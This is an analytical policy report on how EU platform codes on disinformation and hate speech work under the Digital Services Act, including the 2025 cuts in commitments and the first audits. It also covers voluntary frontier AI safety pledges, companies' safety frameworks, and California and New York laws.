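Both works describe advantages in the arrangement. A platform with only a vague duty can choose to address convenient risks and make superficial changes. A code can set specific measures that outsiders can compare across companies. It can also cover the design of a service, such as how a recommendation system spreads false posts, which the DSA addresses in little detail. Griffin's other example is generative AI, which the DSA's drafters had not anticipated. X's silence about Grok illustrates the problem. An explicit commitment to assess built-in chatbots would have made the omission harder to defend, but only if X had signed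 it.

The dangers come from the same legal pressure. Vander Maelen and Griffin warn that the Commission could threaten proceedings to make companies "voluntarily" suppress lawful but controversial content, and that the EU might be overstepping its powers. Griffin notes that the Commission, in its first major guidance on reducing risks, indicated that platforms should remove more Russian disinformation. She also expects companies with large legal departments to dominate the drafting, because smaller companies and civil society groups have far less capacity for the negotiations, which took just over a year for the 2022 code. She is still cautiously optimistic overall.

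The Commission's position, as Breton and Jourová both said in 2023, is that platforms must obey the law even though the code is voluntary. That is legally correct, but it leaves out how much the Commission relies on the code to define what the law requires. Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum for constitutional lawyers, observes that the DSA does not specify how platforms should reduce disinformation, and that the Commission points to the code instead. A platform may use other means, but it has no comparable description of what would be enough to comply.

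The enforcement record suggests that Griffin's phrase "all but inescapable" is too strong. She reads Jourová's warning as confirmation that the Commission is open to treating non-compliance with a code as a violation of Article 35. But Jourová promised only scrutiny, and three and a half years later the Commission has made no such finding against X. Musk's company may be unusually willing to defy regulators, as Vander Maelen and Griffin suggest, so its exit does not prove that Google or Meta would feel equally free to leave. But in 2025 other platforms dropped some of their commitments while remaining signatories, which suggests that they also felt they had some choice.

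### The American objection

In the United States, critics of the DSA go beyond the argument that the code is obligatory in practice. Brussels Signal's *US lawmakers EC weaponising digital rules to muzzle US interests* (2025) reports that Musk backed repeal of the DSA in July 2025 after ADF International, a conservative legal group, claimed that the EU had made the disinformation code legally binding. The claim is legally wrong, because the Commission cannot fine a platform merely for breaking a code or declining to sign one.

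Later that month, the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff published *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), which accuses the EU of using the DSA to compel censorship worldwide. The committee's Democrats replied in *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)* that the law requires companies to remove illegal content, much as US law does for child sexual abuse material. That reply does not answer the objection to the disinformation code, because most disinformation is lawful.

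The Republican staff's second report, the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), deals with the codes directly and calls them "neither voluntary nor consensus-driven". It draws on company documents that the committee obtained by subpoena:

- A record of an April 2021 meeting with TikTok, in which Jourová described the codes as a way to "fill [the] regulatory gap" until binding law arrived.
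- Agendas from the disinformation code's task force, whose subgroups met more than 90 times between late 2022 and 2024. In over a dozen of these meetings the Commission asked platforms about "policy changes" related to disinformation.
- Google emails from June 2023, in which staff wrote that they did not "really have a choice" about taking part, and that the Commission strongly influenced the agendas.
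- Emails from December 2022, in which Commission staff asked signatories about an American documentary on vaccines. YouTube answered that it had removed the film.

The committee's staff chose these documents to support an accusation, but the documents are direct evidence of pressure. The exchange about the film is the most troubling because Vander Maelen and Griffin warned of something close to it six months later. YouTube may have found that the film broke its rules, but officials had used their contacts under a voluntary code to ask about a particular work.

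The staff report overstates what the Google emails show when it presents them as proof that companies had no choice about joining the codes. Its own caption describes the emails as being about subgroup meetings. Google had already signed a code that includes work with the task force, so attending meetings was partly a result of signing. Twitter had also left the whole code less than four weeks earlier.

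The House Judiciary Committee report is least convincing on the fine against X, which it calls the culmination of a decade-long effort to suppress disfavoured narratives. Correcting the three infringements would not require X to remove any posts, and correcting two of them would require it to disclose more. The largest DSA fines so far went to online marketplaces, €550 million for AliExpress and €200 million for Temu. Thunder's *Republican House Judiciary Committee Report Documents Political Censorship in EU* quotes a Commission spokesperson dismissing the report's allegations as "pure nonsense". That reply is too sweeping, given documents showing that officials pressed companies about lawful speech.

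X's court challenge is unlikely to settle whether signing is voluntary, because the decision under appeal does not depend on the code. A Commission finding on information manipulation would come closer to settling it, because the Commission would have to explain what a platform that has not signed must do about disinformation and whether the code's measures are the standard for judging it.

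## How commitments shrank when the disinformation code came under the Digital Services Act

In January 2025, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok dropped almost a third of the measures they had signed in the 2022 disinformation code. They stayed in the code when it became part of the DSA that July. The cuts broke no rule, because the code lets each signatory choose what it signs and withdraw at any time.

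### From code of practice to code of conduct

The signatories had planned the conversion since 2022, and in October 2024 they asked the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services to assess the code. In January 2025 the platforms filed new forms listing the measures they accepted, and the Commission published the forms on 22 January.

On 13 February the Commission and the Board separately concluded that the code met the DSA's conditions. Hermanns notes that both also called on the signatories to develop their rapid response system, a channel for use during elections and crises, and to implement the structural indicators, which had been due in early 2023. The cuts had been public for three weeks, but they did not prevent the code from meeting the conditions, which concern its text and not how much of it each company signs.

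Since the conversion took effect on 1 July 2025, a very large platform's yearly DSA audit must cover the code commitments it has signed. The Commission chose that date so that compliance with the code and the DSA could be audited together, according to a press release republished by EUbusiness. The code also became a benchmark for judging whether a platform does enough to reduce systemic risks under Article 35 of the DSA.

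"Full adherence" to the code may now count as an appropriate measure against risk, according to the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025). Full adherence could mean keeping every commitment in the code, or only those the platform has signed. On the second reading, a platform could make full adherence easier by signing fewer commitments.

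### What the platforms dropped

The best count of the cuts is in *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, published in February 2025 by Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit that had signed the code in 2023. The organisation compared the platforms' forms from 2022 and 2025. It counted 132 measures that a platform could sign, made up of the code's 128 measures and four commitments with no measures listed under them.

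| Service | Measures signed in 2022 | Measures signed in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | −57% |
| Bing Search | 75 | 33 | −56% |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | −53% |
| Google Advertising | 69 | 42 | −39% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 | −25% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Instagram | 113 | 96 | −15% |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | −14% |
| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 | −9% |
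| Messenger | 34 | 31 | −9% |
| **Total** | **845** | **581** | **−31%** |

Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments*, an earlier set of slides, gives totals of 855 and 586. The 2022 total is ten too high because the slides list 23 monitoring measures for Google Advertising, although the code has only 13. Correcting this error barely changes the percentage.

The cuts also varied by topic. The totals below follow from the averages that Democracy Reporting International gives for the 11 services.

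| Section of the code | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Advertising revenue | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Fake accounts and manipulation | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| **Subtotal: disinformation itself** | **490** | **273** | **−44%** |
| Monitoring | 135 | 110 | −19% |
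| Public website | 154 | 135 | −12% |
| Task force | 66 | 63 | −5% |
| **Subtotal: running the code** | **355** | **308** | **−13%** |

The overall drop of 31% understates the change, because platforms dropped 44% of the measures that deal with disinformation itself and mostly kept the ones about running the code. These administrative measures made up 42% of what the platforms had signed up to in 2022 and 53% in 2025.

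Some measures matter more than others, which the count does not reflect. For example, all the platforms withdrew from Commitment 27, under which they would have funded an independent body to vet researchers seeking access to sensitive data. EDMO, the network of researchers and fact-checkers, had been working on such a body since 2023. Google Search and YouTube dropped a promise to publish the main parameters of their recommendation systems. Bing dropped nearly all its commitments on manipulation, including those on deepfakes, a year after the Commission began asking about the risks of its generative AI.

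A company may also keep doing something after it stops promising to do it, so the figures measure how much the platforms were willing to promise but don't show how their services changed.

### The reasons the companies gave

Google wrote that the fact-checking commitments were not a "relevant, pertinent and practicable" way to reduce the risk of disinformation on Search and YouTube. It described its existing measures as "reasonable, proportionate and effective", the wording of Article 35. It also said users had other ways to check facts, but did not list them in the form.

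LinkedIn argued that the fact-checking measures were out of proportion to its risk profile. Democracy Reporting International considers this inconsistent with LinkedIn's own August 2024 risk assessment, in which the company rated election misinformation as likely, its severity as critical and the overall risk as high. LinkedIn also listed work with "external fact-checkers" among its safeguards in that assessment.

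LinkedIn also wrote that the code's measures were unnecessary on top of those already in effect. This may be a defence, since a company can have a high risk under control. But if LinkedIn controls the risk partly through fact-checkers, using them can hardly be disproportionate. Leaving this part of the code mainly freed LinkedIn from reporting on that work and having an auditor check it.

The company also objected that terms such as "media literacy" and "safe design practices" were too vague to audit. It said that one commitment would force it to develop its own technology for showing where an image or video came from, when it preferred to use an existing standard, C2PA. The code names C2PA as an example of a suitable solution, so the company seems to have misread the code.

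TikTok withdrew from every measure on political advertising because it does not allow political ads, although it said it would "endeavour" to continue publishing figures on how it enforces the ban. It kept its commitments to give fact-checkers information and cooperate with them on a financially sustainable basis, but only if other signatories with similar services did the same. Those commitments therefore depend largely on Meta, TikTok's closest competitor still in the code. If Meta leaves the fact-checking section, TikTok can leave too without breaking its commitments.

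Meta kept most of its fact-checking measures for Facebook and Instagram, but said it would keep them under review in light of changes such as the introduction of Community Notes, the system X uses.

### Audits, American politics and redundant promises

The timing suggests that companies cut their commitments because auditors were about to check them, and some of their choices support this. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges". Microsoft Advertising dropped the measure that would have let third parties verify its reports and its enforcement of its advertising policies, along with ten of its 13 measures on monitoring. Google's use of Article 35's language looks like preparation for a legal defence.

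Democracy Reporting International calls the argument about audit risk weak, because the code's measures are more specific than the DSA and so easier to audit. Interface adds that platforms can no longer rely on a framework they helped to write and must now show that new measures satisfy the law. These are good reasons for an auditor to prefer the code, but a company may dislike specific promises because an auditor can more easily find that it has broken one.

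A company that makes more commitments is also more likely to fail at least one. In the 2025 DSA audits, auditors gave negative opinions on only 6% of individual obligations but gave 19 of the 23 services a negative opinion overall, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). If each code measure had an independent 2% chance of failing an audit, a service with LinkedIn's original 99 measures would have a 14% chance of passing them all, and a service with 47 would have a 39% chance.

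Some companies would probably have failed immediately. YouTube said in 2023 that it took no specific action on content that fact-checkers had reviewed. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), an association of fact-checking organisations, examined the reports for the second half of 2024. Google and YouTube had written "not subscribed" in the fact-checking section, although they were still signed up to most of its measures during that period (EFCSN 2025). EFCSN complained in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that platforms were officially abandoning commitments they had ignored for years while still presenting themselves as signatories.

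American politics is another plausible motive. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and accused the fact-checkers of political bias. The Commission published the platforms' new forms on 22 January, two days after Donald Trump returned to office. In a November 2025 policy brief for Interface, Lena-Maria Böswald finds it unsurprising that companies left voluntary commitments when doing so could please the new administration.

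But Meta, which made the most public political gesture, cut far less than Microsoft, which made none. In the same week, the Commission converted the hate speech code, and Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X had all signed the revised version. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice* calls this paradoxical. A company that wanted to please Washington had as much reason to avoid that code, because removing hate speech is at least as contentious in the United States as fact-checking. Audits explain the difference better, because the hate speech code has few commitments and the platforms' average had long exceeded its one numerical target. Politics may still have made the cuts easier, if companies expected the Commission to avoid a confrontation.

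The third explanation is that some promises had become redundant, which is partly true. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU before a new regulation on political advertising took effect in October 2025. A company that carries no political ads has none to label, but it must still decide which ads are political in order to reject them, and the code included measures for agreeing a common definition. Democracy Reporting International had found political actors getting around TikTok's ban on political ads during the Romanian elections, so enforcement figures would still have been useful.

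TikTok signed 24 measures on political advertising in 2022 and told the Commission in its first report that it already banned such ads. It withdrew from those measures only when they were about to become auditable, so the ban does not explain why it withdrew when it did.

Redundant measures on political advertising also explain little of the total decline. Without the political advertising section, the number of measures fell from 740 to 534, or by 28% instead of 31%. Some of the measures dropped elsewhere may also have been redundant, since the DSA has its own rules on recommendation systems and on access to data for vetted researchers. No such overlap exists for fact-checking, where the platforms cut the most.

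Comparing services does not settle why commitments shrank. WhatsApp and Messenger, which Democracy Reporting International describes as in principle outside the DSA's scope, made the smallest cuts. But most of their commitments were probably administrative, and few services cut many of those. Microsoft Advertising, which the Commission had not designated as a very large platform, made the largest cut. But Microsoft also runs Bing and LinkedIn and may have applied one policy to all three. Exposure to audits has the most direct support of the three explanations, and it also accounts for cuts on topics and by companies that the other two do not explain.

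### What the platforms did next

In March 2026 the platforms published their first reports since the conversion, covering July to December 2025. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) lists reports from Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, with separate chapters on elections and the war in Ukraine. Such reports can contain data available nowhere else. Until 2025 they were the only source for how many researchers had applied to each platform for public data and how many it had turned down. When a company drops a measure, its report no longer includes the questions about that measure.

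Google withdrew from fact-checking in practice as well as on paper. EFCSN's *The Great Retreat* (2026) records that Google discontinued the fact-check snippet in its search results, which had shown users a fact-checker's verdict on a claim.

Meta has so far kept its fact-checkers in Europe. Its press office said that the changes of January 2025 applied only in the United States, according to XYZ's *Meta’s fact-checking U-turn*, a Polish report. The company still described working with outside fact-checkers in the EU in Facebook's *Report March 2026* (2026). But it had not committed to this for the longer term. It was still evaluating how the January announcement should affect its European practices, according to Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, its full report for the second half of 2025.

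The DSA may be part of the reason for Meta's caution. Press freedom and journalists' groups had asked the Commission to investigate the risks of ending fact-checking in Europe, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Stephan Mündges, who had studied the platforms' first reports and now spoke for EFCSN, told Jahangir (2025, *The EU’s Code of Practice on Disinformation*) that if Meta replaced fact-checking with Community Notes in Europe, it would have to show that they worked.

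However, the law cannot be the whole reason. PolitiFact reported that Meta had fact-checking arrangements in about 119 countries at the time of the announcement, and most of those are outside the EU. A spokesperson said fact-checkers would stay active everywhere except the United States, according to CDP Institute's *Meta Retains Fact-Checking Outside U.S.; Google Drops It in Europe*.

In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Begeek's *Meta veut remplacer le fact-checking par les Community Notes* (2026) describes this as a possible first step towards replacing fact-checkers there, although Meta has kept them for now. The article also reports that only 3% of the content debunked by the news agency AFP received a note on Instagram, which is a reason to doubt that notes are an adequate substitute. Choosing Latin America over the EU would make sense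 if the DSA makes such a change riskier, but Meta could have had other reasons.

### The first audits of the codes

Auditors started with the hate speech code because it was converted first. They covered it in the DSA audits that platforms published in late 2025. KPMG, an accounting firm, compared the results for the seven very large platforms that had signed it.

| Service | Auditor's opinion on the hate speech code |
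|---|---|
| YouTube | Negative |
| LinkedIn | Positive with comments |
| Snapchat | Positive with comments (inferred by KPMG) |
| Facebook and Instagram | No overall opinion, because of open Commission investigations |
| X | No opinion on any commitment |
| TikTok | Code not yet included in the audit |

Only three of the seven services received a usable result. The opinions auditors gave on the softer commitments, such as cooperating with other organisations and raising awareness, were all positive. The problems concerned the central promise to review notices and remove illegal hate speech.

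Even there, the audits added little new information. For YouTube and LinkedIn, the auditors' opinion on this promise followed from their opinion on Article 16 of the DSA, which already requires platforms to handle notices of illegal content properly. YouTube's negative opinion therefore does not show that it missed the code's 24-hour target, though it is more consistent with INACH's low figures for YouTube than with the Commission's favourable conclusion.

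Platforms choose and pay their auditors, but auditors can still be strict. Pornhub has refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The first negative opinion had not changed the company's policy.

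A more serious weakness is that the audits lack a common standard. Mündges told Jahangir that the DSA leaves platforms "wiggle room" to set the benchmarks against which auditors assess them. Böswald found that there was no standard method for auditing compliance with a code and no consistent way to judge the quality of an audit.

In 2025, for example, auditors differed in how they treated open investigations. Facebook and Instagram faced so many that their auditor gave no overall opinion. X's auditor was in the same situation but gave a negative opinion, even though its conclusion on every obligation it had assessed was positive or positive with comments. As a result, the audits are least informative about some of the platforms that the Commission most suspects of breaking the rules.

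Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that the disinformation code entered the audits a year later, in the cycle covering 2025 to 2026. Platforms were still publishing the audit reports when Scott and Jahangir surveyed the available ones on 1 December 2026, so it is too early to compare the signatories' results.

The audit rules favour companies that signed up to fewer commitments, because auditors do not check commitments that a platform has dropped. A platform that signed 99 measures and kept 90 would have nine failures to explain, while one that signed 47 and kept them all would have a clean record despite doing about half as much.

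In a brief for Interface, Böswald warns that a platform could then use a good result on its remaining commitments to defend its compliance more generally. She recommends that audits take the level of commitment into account, so that platforms cannot avoid scrutiny by dropping selected commitments. She does not say how, but an auditor could, for instance, report how many of the available measures a platform had signed alongside how many it had kept.

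When a platform drops a commitment, its general duty to reduce systemic risks still applies in that area, and auditors must assess whether it meets that duty. The DSA does not require platforms to show that their alternatives are at least as effective as the code's measures, though Democracy Reporting International says platforms must do so. A platform can therefore argue that a weaker measure still satisfies Article 35.

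Auditors have also found this duty among the hardest to judge. KPMG reports that the duty attracted some of the highest numbers of "positive with comments" opinions, and attributes this to the law's broad and subjective wording. For several social media platforms, auditors reached no conclusion on the duty because the Commission was still investigating. When a platform replaces a specific promise on fact-checking with this general duty, auditors can therefore often no longer decide whether it has complied.

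## Frontier AI pledges without a monitoring regulator: the White House and Seoul commitments

Seven American AI companies made eight promises to the White House in July 2023. In May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made another set at a summit in Seoul. The Commission checked the platform codes, but no public body had the job of checking either set of AI pledges. Academics and campaign groups have done most of that work, largely by reading what the companies publish about themselves.

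### Eight promises to the White House

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists what the companies agreed to do:

- test models for dangerous abilities and societal risks, with outside experts taking part (known as red-teaming);
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
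- reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks;
- publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations;
- prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.

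The White House text sets no deadlines. In the July 2023 version, promises that mention models cover only those more powerful than any released by then. When the eight companies joined in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced one. Some promises include outside oversight, but according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023), they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

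A threat of law backed the promises, as it had the platform codes. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The threat soon faded at federal level when the next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, though nobody withdrew the pledges.

### What Seoul added

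The Seoul commitments asked for something more specific, a frontier safety framework. This is a company's published policy on which model capabilities it regards as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Each signatory promised to:

1. publish a framework on severe risks by the next AI summit, which took place in France in February 2025;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it;
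3. explain what it would do if a model reached a threshold;
4. not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists 16 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere, Mistral AI, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver, Samsung and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that other organisations joined later, up to February 2025.

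The fourth promise is stronger than anything in the platform codes because it could stop a company from selling its main product. But each company sets its own thresholds, whereas the hate speech code applied the same numerical target to every company. A company that sets its thresholds high enough will never have to stop selling.

The need for monitoring was already clear before the Seoul summit. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. The magazine asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, and the government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

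### Who published a framework

The deadline worked reasonably well for the largest companies. Several, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published their frameworks in the week or so before the French summit. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies in March 2025, when 20 had signed the commitments. One of the 12, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had published only a draft. It said it would revise the draft within three months but took about six.

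Some signatories had not published the frameworks they promised more than a year after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found none from Mistral or Z.ai, about 17 months late. The commitments provide for no formal consequences, so neither company faced any under them.

A promise to publish a document by a deadline is the easiest kind for outsiders to check, and more than half the signatories met the deadline or came close. It is harder to tell whether the documents commit the companies to anything.

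### Scoring companies against the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check of the 2023 promises. The team split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two team members independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

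The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%.

| Promise or part of a promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% average |
| Rewards for outside reporting | 34% average; eight companies at zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% average; eleven companies at zero |
| Reporting capabilities | All 16 companies |
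| Sharing non-public information with government | OpenAI and Anthropic only |
| Helping citizens understand AI | No company |

The watermarking result is less impressive than it looks. Eight of the companies make no audio or image models, and they received full marks because they had nothing to watermark. Without those 32 free points, the average across all promises falls from 53% to 50%. (For weight security, the paper's results section gives 22.9% instead of 17%, but the lower figure fits the company scores it describes.)

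Wang and colleagues report that the two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of decisions and call this substantial. On yes-or-no questions where about half the answers are yes, two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore about halfway between chance and perfect, so small differences between companies' scores mean little. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague, and it is hard to say what would count as "advancing privacy", for instance.

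They also find that early signatories scored higher than late ones, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored higher than non-members. These are nearly the same finding, because the forum's six members are the seven original signatories minus Inflection, which scored 37%. The original seven may have taken their promises more seriously. They may also have agreed to things they were already doing, as Griffin suspects of the platforms that helped draft the EU codes, or had more staff to write documentation.

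### What public documents can and cannot show

A score of this kind depends on both whether a company kept a promise and whether it published proof. A company that kept 27 of the 30 promises but documented only 15 of them would score 50%, the same as a company that kept only 15 and documented them all.

The gap is probably widest for weight security, since describing defences in detail helps thieves. Some of the 11 companies that scored zero may therefore have good security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that, apart from promising public reports, the companies never agreed to publish such evidence.

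The score can also be too high, because the scorers relied on each company's own account and gave credit for constructive steps even when the company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it partners with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

The score also cannot show whether the pledges changed anything. Every company reports what its models can do, but companies have a reason to do this without a pledge, because it advertises the models. Measuring the pledges' effect would have required a record of what each company was doing before July 2023. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, which would at least help to show what had changed.

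Public scoring is better at exposing missing documents. If a company promised to publish a report and nobody can find one, the evidence that it broke the promise is close to conclusive. Unlike the 2022 disinformation code, the AI pledges have no common reporting form, so outside assessors have to write their own questions, which differ from one assessor to the next.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI regulation, publishes a broader assessment about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

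| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not assessed | 0.33 | F |

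The scale runs from 0 to 4.3, and the earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower in 2026, but the changes for the top three are too small to mean much. The 2026 edition also added one reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

The reviewers' comments on the frameworks are more informative than the grades. The thresholds are rarely quantitative, so outsiders cannot tell what test result would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's own Safety Advisory Group. Meta's framework gives its board no power over model releases. xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, which makes its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

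The timing of tests is another weakness. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model finished only after the model had been in broad use inside the company. No other company disclosed when outside testing took place relative to internal use, so the others may do no better.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several members of the panel are prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose safety controls depend on the businesses that use them. Two of the ten indicators on information sharing also give some reason for caution, because they reward companies for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a statement against superintelligence that the institute organised.

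These objections apply mostly to the grades. Strict grading could explain why no company scored above C+, but not why Mistral and Z.ai have no framework or why four companies changed the text of theirs.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation that a company broke its pledges concerns the timing of a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and opened it to all users of its Gemini app within days, without first publishing a model card.

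In early April Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that Google regarded the release as experimental and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. Doshi said the company had already done safety testing. Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. Critics complained that it contained little detail about the tests, and Google published more later that month.

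In August 2025, 60 members of the UK Parliament from several parties signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google of failing to honour its commitments and asked it to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and disclose which outside bodies tested each model and when.

Google replied in a statement to TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo rigorous safety checks, some of them by the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute).

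The parliamentarians have the better argument on whether this was a release. In the White House text, companies promised reports for "all new significant model public releases", and a model that anyone could use seems public even if it was called experimental, since the label did not limit what people could do with it.

The text sets no deadline, so a report published three weeks after the model's release arguably still complies. But the delay defeated much of the purpose of reporting, because outsiders could not consider the risks before the model was in use. The parliamentarians asked when the public would learn about the tests, and Google replied only that it had done them.

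Nobody had the authority to decide whether the company had met its commitments, and the dispute ended with a letter and a press statement. Under the platform codes, the Commission would at least have had to give its view.

### How companies rewrote their frameworks

A company can also avoid breaking a pledge by changing it. The most important changes in 2025 and 2026 concern what companies will do if a model becomes too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

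| Company | What became weaker | What became stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A commitment to pause alone became a promise to consider pausing, depending on competitors | Outside review of its risk reports and of whether it follows its procedures |
| OpenAI | It may adjust its requirements in response to competitors | No comparable addition singled out |
| Google DeepMind | Earlier pause commitments no longer have any real effect | New coverage of manipulation, misaligned models and use inside the company |
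| Meta | Pause commitments are weaker | More detailed analysis of threats, and provisions on loss of control |

Anthropic's change drew the most criticism because its promise had been the clearest. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3.0, from February 2026, instead makes recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not commit to following on its own. One reviewer for the institute's index wrote that the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

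Anthropic reasoned that if it stopped while others carried on, less careful companies would set the pace and the world would be no safer. OpenAI had used similar reasoning in April 2025, when it revised its framework to allow itself to relax requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

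The argument has some force. A company that pauses alone loses a great deal and delays dangerous capabilities only until its rivals catch up. But competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the original promise and took credit for it.

Conditional promises can still work, because companies that would each pause if the others did could all pause together. They would need to know what triggers the pause and be able to verify that the others have stopped. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said they could support a slowdown or pause on such terms. The Future of Life Institute points out that their proposals do not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. These companies also have no outside monitor, although a promise that depends on competitors needs outside monitoring more than an unconditional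 one does.

TikTok did the same in 2025, when it kept its commitments to fact-checkers only on condition that similar services kept theirs. The platforms cut their commitments when auditors were about to check them, and AI companies may have a similar motive, because some of the new laws penalise a company for breaking its own framework. The timing only partly supports this explanation, and competition is the better one so far. OpenAI added its clause on competitors before any American state had passed such a law. Anthropic changed its policy after California's law took effect, but it had already published a separate framework to comply with that law.

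The additions in the table suggest that a law can get companies to publish fuller frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies did so as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, where many of them have signed the GPAI Code. The frameworks became longer and covered more risks, but the promise to stop became weaker.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 turned several of the voluntary promises into legal duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They must:

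- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a transparency report no later than the day they deploy a new frontier model;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- not retaliate against employees who report serious risks.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for companies of that size, but the law gives a public official the power to ask whether a company kept its written commitments. It would also have helped in the Gemini dispute by setting a deadline and giving someone the authority to decide whether an experimental release counts.

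New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law (Future of Life Institute, *Wrapping up 2025*, 2025). The act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

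Neither California nor New York requires companies to get approval before releasing a model, and companies still write their own thresholds. A company with a vague framework can therefore comply more easily than one with a precise one, just as a platform with fewer code commitments has fewer for its auditor to check.

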